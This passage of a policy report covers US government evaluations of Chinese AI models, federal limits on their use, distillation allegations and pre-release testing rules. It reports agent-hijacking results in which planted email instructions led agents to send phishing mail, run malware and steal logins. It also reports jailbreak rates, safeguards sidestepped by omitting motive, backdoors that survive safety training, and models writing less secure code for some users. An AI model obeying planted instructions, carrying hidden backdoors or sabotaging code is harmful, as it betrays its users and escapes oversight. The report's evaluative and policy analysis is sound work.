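CAISI began with DeepSeek, comparing three of the company's models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including some that were public and others it had built with universities and other agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, according to NIST. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. On general knowledge the two countries' models were nearly level. CAISI listed these scores, in percent, when it assessed another Chinese model that December:

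| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss (open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
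| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made it "clear that American AI dominates". That was fair for GPT-5, but gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, beat DeepSeek's V3.1 at hacking and did worse on the other six benchmarks. A company that wanted to run a model on its own machines could still have had good reason to pick DeepSeek.

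The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. For instance, an employee might ask an agent to summarize her email, and one message might tell the agent to send her password to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

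CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique. With it, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones on politically sensitive questions. CAISI also reported that they cost more to use, since one American model performed about as well as V3.1 for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

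Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results are a good reason not to give an agent built on R1-0528 access to a company's email, but they provide little evidence about foreign AI in general because CAISI tested only one company's models.

### Four later assessments

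| Model | Results published | Overall ability | Hacking | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 12, 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0% on Cybench; GPT-5 scored 73.5% | Heavy political censorship in Chinese, little in English; few downloads |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | About eight months behind; similar to GPT-5 | About 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond; GPT-5.5 scored 71% | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
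| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 17, 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Resisted public hijacking attacks; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 23, 2026 | Not assessed | 32.2% on ExploitBench; leading American models averaged 76.2% | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

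The assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking shows that political bias can depend heavily on language. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and a very low share in Spanish and Arabic. An American business working only in English would rarely notice the bias, but one that used the model to answer Chinese-speaking customers might. The assessments of the three later models include no political results, although the White House had asked for them.

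GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks that put malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. It then used an automated system to design attacks for each model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones.

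GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. When CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose, the model refused most of them. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in 10 longer tasks that involved building working attacks without an obviously malicious purpose, so a criminal could get help by leaving out the motive.

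CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. Their main benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable American models, which the evaluators did not name, reached it on an average of 20 flaws. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives average scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the American models.

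The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once given access, though the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

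These results are reassuring about the American lead, but less so for small companies with weak defenses, because attackers would soon be able to run the model privately. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released the weights after the test.

### Turning scores into months

To estimate how far a Chinese model trails, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. From a table of right and wrong answers, they estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the chance that a model will solve a task as:

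chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

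CAISI measures the lag in months by comparing release dates. V4 Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also plots, by date, the models that were better than any earlier one from the same country, and fits a straight line for each country. The American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

Random error in the scores barely affects this figure. If GPT-5's score was close to V4 Pro's, American models gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks of progress.

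The choice of tests matters much more. Britain's AISI put V4 Pro only five months behind on narrow hacking tasks. But on "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than an American model released seven months earlier that was not among the leaders in hacking even then. AISI estimated that recent open models lag by four to seven months in hacking overall, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Even CAISI's own figures for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are not strictly comparable, because they cover different subjects. CAISI gave each subject equal weight. The subjects for V4 Pro included abstract reasoning, in which it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The results for GLM-5.2 cover only hacking, programming, science and mathematics. Leaving out abstract reasoning, in which Chinese models may be weak, could have made GLM-5.2's lag look shorter.

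A single ability score also hides differences between subjects. V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on all three mathematics benchmarks, close to GPT-5.5, but solved less than half as many of the harder hacking exercises as GPT-5.5 did. The eight-month figure is therefore not a reliable guide for either a school looking for a mathematics tutor or an official worried about attacks on power stations.

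### Disputes over the comparisons

Outsiders cannot check all of CAISI's work, because some of its benchmarks are private. One of them, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although DeepSeek had reported results that put the two models about level. A skeptic could suspect CAISI of picking tests on which Chinese models do badly.

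CAISI replies that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Private tasks also have an advantage, since a developer cannot have trained a model on them, deliberately or by accident. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 on a public test, the collection of hacking exercises that CAISI has published, where it scored about 32% and Opus 4.6 scored about 46%.

PortBench and the hacking exercises require long sequences of actions, and V4 Pro may be weaker at those than at answering exam questions. The difference in scores therefore does not prove that DeepSeek trained the model on public test questions.

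CAISI reproduced some of the developers' published results to make sure that it had set up the Chinese models properly. It used the settings that developers recommended, and gave the models equal budgets and the same basic agent software. For GLM-5.2, it also used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. The British evaluators said that they had probably underestimated open models slightly, because they had not tried to get the best possible performance out of them.

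The choice of American models is also open to question. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that the 2025 comparison left out xAI's Grok. Adding another strong American model could not have narrowed the gap between DeepSeek and the best model. The failure to name Kimi K3's competitors is a more serious problem, because readers cannot tell whether the public could use the models that averaged 76.2%.

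The 2025 evaluation's cost comparison was weak because CAISI relied on a single American model to make the broad claim that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. In 2026 CAISI explained its selection more fully, saying it had ruled out American models that were significantly worse than the Chinese model, V4 Pro, or significantly more expensive per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

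Token prices are a poor guide to these costs. V4 Pro's developer charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but less for output and only a fifth as much for input that the system had recently processed. That last discount can matter a great deal because an agent processes much of the same material again at every step. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task. CAISI therefore compared the total cost of tasks that both models had solved.

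The British institute found a much larger saving when it compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, an older closed model of similar hacking ability, on tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, these tasks cost an average of $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. This comparison is more useful for estimating what an attacker could save, while CAISI's is more useful to a buyer who wants a cheap general model.

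Some critics also doubt CAISI's neutrality. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI probably had a political agenda, and objected that its chart for V4 Pro showed the American lead growing while independent measurements showed it staying about the same. CAISI is part of a department whose secretary used CAISI's results to promote American products. But CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheap and that GLM-5.2 was hard to hijack, which it would be unlikely to do if it were only trying to make Chinese models look bad.

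The chart and the eight-month lag can also give different impressions of the same results. If American models start improving faster, Chinese models will fall further behind in points even if they still match American models from eight months earlier.

### The weights and the developer's app

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* reported that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to a Chinese military company. This concerns people who use DeepSeek's own service, such as its app, but not people or companies that download the weights and run them on their own servers.

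CAISI mostly tested the weights. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models used for comparison from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI did the same in the 2025 evaluation. CAISI warned that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards, because a service can have extra filters around the model.

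The hijacking and political results therefore apply to a company that runs its own copy, at least until it makes changes. It could retrain the model, filter incoming email or require approval before the agent sends messages. The hijacking tests show what might happen without such precautions.

For the misuse tests, CAISI compared closed American models, with their filters switched on, to Chinese models with no added filters. Users would normally encounter the models this way, but it means that part of the American advantage came from how companies provide their models rather than from better training. An American open-weight model without filters might have done less well. For the ability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters so that refusals would not lower their scores.

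Jailbreaking results are a weaker measure of misuse risk for open models than for closed ones, because users can remove the refusals from downloaded weights. A low jailbreak rate shows only that misuse takes more than a clever prompt. The 94% result for R1-0528 is still useful to a bank that wants to offer customers a chatbot, since customers could use the same jailbreak but would have no access to the weights.

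CAISI also based its price comparisons on hosted services, using the prices developers charged per token. The comparisons therefore do not show what a company would pay to run its own copy of V4 Pro.

CAISI has not reported searching any of these models for backdoors, although looking for them is one of its tasks. A model with a backdoor could pass every test described here. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee warned in November 2026 that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways Chinese models differ.

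### Does this amount to the monitoring NTIA proposed?

CAISI does one part of what NTIA recommended in 2024, since the lag it reports in months is close to the "policymaking runway" that NTIA wanted officials to measure. The British institute said such a figure is useful because defenders with access to the best closed models can use the interval to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

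CAISI's assessments do not include the thresholds and planned responses that NTIA also wanted. When Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack, the evaluators published the result but did not link it to a response, such as a warning to small businesses or help with repairs. The government has restricted some of its own use of Chinese models, but those restrictions do not stop attackers elsewhere from running them.

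CAISI usually tests models only after their release, but its results for Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, which gave defenders a little notice.

NTIA wanted officials to weigh benefits as well as risks, but CAISI's hacking tests mainly measure what an attacker could do. In the same week as the Kimi K3 assessment, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off an attempted break-in by OpenAI models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A benchmark that counts successful attacks would not capture that benefit. CAISI has also looked at how widely people use Chinese models, which NTIA wanted officials to follow, but download counts do not show who is using a model or for what.

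The monitoring may also have lapsed. CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 3-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot announced in October 2026. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the world's best open-weight model once its weights came out on November 4. On one index, it matched a closed American model released only 93 days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). CAISI's tests could have shown whether the gap in hacking ability had narrowed as much.

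The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has called for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). It wants the assessments to cover jailbreaking and agent hijacking, and the government's cybersecurity agency to issue alerts. CAISI took a week to publish its limited results on Kimi K3 and a month to publish its full assessment of GLM-5.2. Three days might be enough for a first warning about hacking, but probably not to set up a very large model on government servers and check that it works properly. A short early notice followed by a fuller report would suit both security teams, who need to act quickly, and buyers, who can usually wait a few weeks.

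## Limits on Chinese models in federal use

CAISI can report that a Chinese model is easy to hijack, but it cannot stop an agency from using it. Congress and individual departments set the limits on federal use, and most so far concern DeepSeek. These limits apply to the government and its suppliers, and private companies remain free to use Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found no blanket ban as of mid-October 2026.

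### The app, the weights and products built on them

A ban on "DeepSeek" can cover the company's app, the weights running on American servers, or other companies' products built on those weights, and these carry quite different risks.

An employee who uses DeepSeek's app or website sends the company whatever she types, and opening an account also gives it personal information. In an order quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warns that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services broad access to private companies' systems. DHS also cites research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

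An agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers avoids all of this, because the weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves. Some older file formats can contain hidden programs as well as the weights, but an agency can require a format that prevents this.

The model's behavior is still a risk. The model may slant its answers or obey instructions that an attacker has planted in an email. According to the Manhattan Institute, several Chinese models also write less secure code for some users than for others. If the agency gives the model access to email and the internet, such behavior could also leak data.

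A product built on the weights carries the same risks, and the buyer may not know about them. An American company could sell a document search tool under its own name with a retrained DeepSeek model inside. It could also build a tool that looks identical to users but runs on DeepSeek's API, which would send the agency's documents to China.

### From staff notices to a removal order

Agencies began restricting DeepSeek within days of R1's release. In January 2025 the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and NASA barred its products from government devices and networks. In March the Commerce Department told staff not to open DeepSeek's apps or websites on government equipment. These internal notices became public through the press. The Navy's and NASA's were broader than Commerce's, but none included a purchasing rule for software that another company had built on DeepSeek's weights.

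Some members of Congress also started with the DeepSeek app. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a proposal that would cover the app and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. OMB would have 60 days after enactment to write standards for removing the software. An agency that ran DeepSeek's model weights on its own server could argue that it was using neither an application nor a service from High Flyer.

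On July 24, 2026, DHS went much further, ordering civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products at once or seek an exception. It issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from federal technology. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not apply to national security systems.

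DHS does not seem to have used "implementations" in a settled technical sense. It warns that "the models themselves" may contain malware or other weaknesses, so its concern is not limited to data sent to China. The order therefore probably covers the app, the weights and products built on them.

The public learned of the order three months later, when DHS published it in the Federal Register on October 20. Nagle (2026) drew attention to the delay in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. The delay matters because agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. Counting from July 24, the deadline was September 22, though the notice does not say exactly how to count the days. A vendor that first learned of the order from the notice would have been four weeks too late to ask its agency customer to apply.

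An agency that applies needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission, and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, decides on the application. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic until the products are gone. Monitoring could detect a tool that calls DeepSeek's API, but a copy of the weights running entirely inside the agency would produce no traffic to China.

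A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, and that the American order does not apply to private businesses or individuals. Federal contractors are a partial exception, since a standard contract clause can apply such orders to the technology they use in government work.

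### The Pentagon's ban

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer. The section also covers AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran more generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

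AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* describes two categories. "Covered artificial intelligence" means AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and their associates, while "covered artificial intelligence companies" are those on certain government lists or under foreign influence. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reads the act as requiring the Pentagon to remove such AI from its systems and devices and stop acquiring it.

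The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for work such as counterterrorism. This exception is sensible because without it, military specialists could not study the models that an opponent might use against them.

The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly disclosed how it applies section 1532, including how many waivers it has granted and how it treats American products that contain Chinese weights.

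In June 2026, a different Pentagon list, of Chinese military companies, grew to 188 firms, including Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. A ban on direct defense contracts with those firms took effect on June 30. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened legal action, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). The fiscal 2026 NDAA also restricts intelligence agencies' contracts with Chinese military companies, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*

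A ban on direct contracts does little to limit the use of Qwen, since nobody needs a contract with Alibaba to download it. A ban on buying listed companies' goods and services through other suppliers is due to follow in June 2027 and could have more effect.

### The distillation dispute

American officials also accuse Chinese developers of building their models by distilling American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Defense One (2026) reported. The same month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to distill OpenAI's models by "new, obfuscated methods".

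The White House took up the complaint on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, sent agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum describes industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mostly in China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaking to extract abilities from American models.

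The memorandum names no companies. It tells agencies to share intelligence with American developers, help them strengthen their defenses and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web noted that it is a policy statement, not a binding regulation, and came with no sanctions. The next day the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments and sent a separate message to Beijing, according to a cable described in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

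The most detailed official account is the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. They describe a gray market of "transfer stations", which relay requests to American companies while hiding their origin, and of premium subscriptions that teams of developers share. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

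Two companies and three agencies have reported that Chinese developers collected outputs on a large scale, and there is little reason to doubt them. It is harder to establish how much those outputs contributed to the developers' work, though the agencies call distillation its "critical core."

If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Quantity is a poor guide to their effect, because a small set of well-reasoned answers can teach a model a great deal late in its training. But the small share suggests the developers still had to do most of the training some other way.

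Some details of the advisory are also puzzling. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models listed. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain part of the mismatch in dates. The list for Moonshot includes a version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI gives away, so nobody needs a false account to use it.

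The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

The developers have said less. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained some. Its response does not address the fraudulent accounts Anthropic described.

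The distillation dispute has little direct effect on whether an agency can safely run a Chinese model. Even if Moonshot did copy Claude, that would not make Kimi K3 more likely to leak a tax record. DHS signed its removal order six weeks before the distillation advisory came out, so the order does not cite it. But the allegations give Congress another reason to punish the developers.

### Pending bills and the Entity List

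Several proposals would widen the limits, and none of them was law by early December 2026:

- Section 1651 of the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill would extend restrictions to derivative models, meaning models that someone has made from a Chinese one. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October. By then the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had come through committee. The chambers have to agree on one text.
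- The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill of June 2025, would bar all agencies from AI made by companies tied to China and other adversaries unless Congress and OMB approved, according to MeriTalk. The government would keep a public list of the models.
- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) deals with distillation. It would have the government identify the companies responsible and authorize sanctions on them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The last step recorded in Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is a committee vote on April 22.
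- The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) is a separate House bill.

Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

H.R. 8283 would also prompt officials to consider putting offenders on the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Zhou found that Commerce had not listed anyone for distillation as of October. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy institute memo, calls for further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

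Putting a company on the Entity List limits exports to it, so a listing would not remove the company's models from American computers. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, when it was called Zhipu, for reasons unrelated to distillation. It was still able to publish GLM-5.2, and CAISI downloaded the weights.

The bill's other penalty is sanctions under a 1977 emergency powers law, which can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company. That would stop an American firm from paying for DeepSeek's API. It is less clear whether sanctions could block free weights, because the same law generally prevents the president from restricting the import of "informational materials", and whether weights qualify is unsettled.

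### Selling an agency software built on Qwen

Suppose a company in Virginia downloads a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tunes it on 20,000 benefit letters and sells the result as a tool that summarizes claims. The software runs on servers in Virginia, and Alibaba receives neither data nor money. Whether the company may sell it depends on the buyer:

| Buyer or rule | Would it stop the sale? |
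|---|---|
| Civilian agency, under the DHS order | No. The order names DeepSeek, not Alibaba |
| Civilian agency, under OMB's purchasing rules | Not by themselves. The agency should prefer American AI and may ask where training took place |
| Pentagon, under section 1532 | Probably, if the fine-tuned model still counts as Chinese AI. A waiver is possible |
| Section 1651, if enacted | Probably, because it reaches derivative models |
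| No Adversarial AI Act, if enacted | It would depend on the public list and on how officials treated modified versions |
| Private bank | No |

The Pentagon's case is the difficult one because the seller and the software are American, but Alibaba did nearly all the training. Fine-tuning on 20,000 letters takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model. A cautious contracting officer would treat the tool as Chinese AI. The company could reply that Alibaba has no influence over the tool and could not change or withdraw it.

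A small difference in the starting model could change the result for the civilian agency. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models further on R1's answers and published them under its own name. If the Virginia company had started with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the DHS order would probably exclude its tool. The order would probably also exclude a tool built on DeepSeek's version of Llama, even though Meta, an American company, did most of the training.

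To apply any of these rules, an agency has to know which base model a vendor used. A vendor that fine-tuned an Alibaba model in Virginia can truthfully say "we trained it in Virginia" without disclosing where the model came from. The agency would learn more by asking which published model the vendor started from, and which exact files. If the vendor shares its weights, an expert can check the answer, because light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. If the agency can use the tool only through an API, it has to take the vendor's word.

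### How far the limits should reach

Supporters of broad limits worry most about behavior that tests miss. Because nobody can reliably find a backdoor in a model, these supporters treat the developer's nationality as a warning sign. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a sponsor of the No Adversarial AI Act, wants a "clear firewall" between adversaries' AI and the government, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025).

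This is also the best argument for covering derivative models. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., Anthropic, 2024) showed that backdoors planted in models could survive further safety training. Training on the Virginia company's 20,000 letters would probably not remove any backdoor in Qwen.

Dependence on Chinese developers is a weaker reason for limits. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen models, agencies that had built many tools on them would keep their copies, but they would get no improvements and would eventually have to move to another model. Switching would be expensive, though less disruptive than losing a closed model overnight.

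Another argument is that Chinese models compete unfairly. If Chinese developers save money through state support or distillation and then give their models away, American developers of open models have trouble recovering their costs. Federal purchases of Qwen-based software would add to the problem. But the Manhattan Institute attributes much of the models' low price to their weights being public. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller companies can host the same model, and competition pushes their prices toward the cost of computing. The same competition would benefit American open models.

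The main argument against broad limits is that an agency can isolate open weights and test them itself. Testing does not prove that a model is harmless, but isolation limits the damage it can do. A ban by origin would treat a model that translates public Chinese reports on a disconnected computer, which poses very little risk, the same as an AI agent with access to personnel files.

Broad limits would also cost American firms money and would be hardest on small vendors. The Virginia company would have to either rebuild its tool on another model, test it again and perhaps accept worse results, or maintain one version for the government and another for everyone else.

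Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban on open-weight models and would rather give buyers a better alternative. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards, and pay only on delivery. Agencies that need customized models would favor secure American open ones. He also suggests that closed-model companies sell American open developers the right to distill their models. His plan would cost far more than a purchasing ban, but it would also help private companies, which remain free to choose Qwen.

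The most practical objection to rules on derivatives is that descent can be hard to prove. A company could use Alibaba's Qwen only to write practice questions and answers, then train an American model on them. The finished model would contain none of Qwen's weights, so comparing the two models' weights would not reveal the connection. If the law still counted it as a derivative, the same reasoning would make Kimi K3 partly a derivative of Claude. A rule limited to models that start from Chinese weights would be easier to enforce and would still cover the models most likely to inherit a backdoor.

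## Pre-release testing and the safeguards that remained

Purchasing rules do not stop a criminal from downloading a model and running it on a rented server. Since January 2025 the federal government has dealt with that danger through voluntary testing, safeguards outside the models, and ordinary criminal law. In June 2026 President Trump added a classified test of models' hacking ability, but officials have reportedly left American open-weight models out of it.

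### What can still reach an open model

CAISI's predecessor signed the first testing agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let it evaluate models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The administration did not disclose the terms. An agreement could cover an open model, since at least one signatory, OpenAI, publishes the weights of some of its models. But companies that have not signed an agreement have no obligations to CAISI, and its known partners are all American.

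After a release, CAISI can test the weights without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it can only warn people about what it finds.

The Action Plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating advanced models for national security risks, such as help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons. It also recommended biosecurity steps that do not require access to any model. Research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on the institutions to report their own compliance. OSTP would organize information sharing among suppliers about suspicious customers.

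A supplier that checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences can refuse suspicious ones, whichever model the customer used. But a private buyer with no federal grant can look for a supplier that does not screen, and a biological design tool might produce a harmful sequence unlike any on the list.

After a model is released, criminal law applies to people who misuse it. Trump's June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer break-ins and wire fraud when someone uses AI to get into a computer illegally. In a law firm's analysis, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect the Justice Department to bring such cases. Open weights make these cases harder to investigate because a private copy leaves no record with any company, whereas the provider of a closed model may have a record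 of what a suspect asked.

Congress also addressed the clearest harm NTIA found. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not regulate the image generators themselves, many of which people run at home.

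As a further safeguard, the June order directed the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Once a hospital has installed a fix, attackers cannot use that flaw against the hospital, whether they use an open or a closed model.

| Measure | Before an open model's release | After its release |
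|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Yes, if the developer has signed one and submits the model | CAISI can test the weights but cannot withdraw them |
| The Action Plan's security evaluations | Yes, with the developer's cooperation | Yes, for American and foreign models |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Yes, whichever model the customer used |
| Criminal law | No | Yes, against people who misuse the model |
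| Clearinghouse for software flaws | It can distribute fixes in advance | Yes, where organizations install the fixes |
| Review under the June order | Not for American open models, according to press reports | No |

None of these measures lets officials stop a developer from publishing.

### The order of June 2, 2026

In early May, the White House's cyber office was working on a plan that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Order 14409, which Trump signed four weeks later, makes participation voluntary for developers. It also deals only with hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify for review.

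The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a process with four steps, as the text on the White House website sets out:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold.
2. A developer asks whether a model it is working on passes. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
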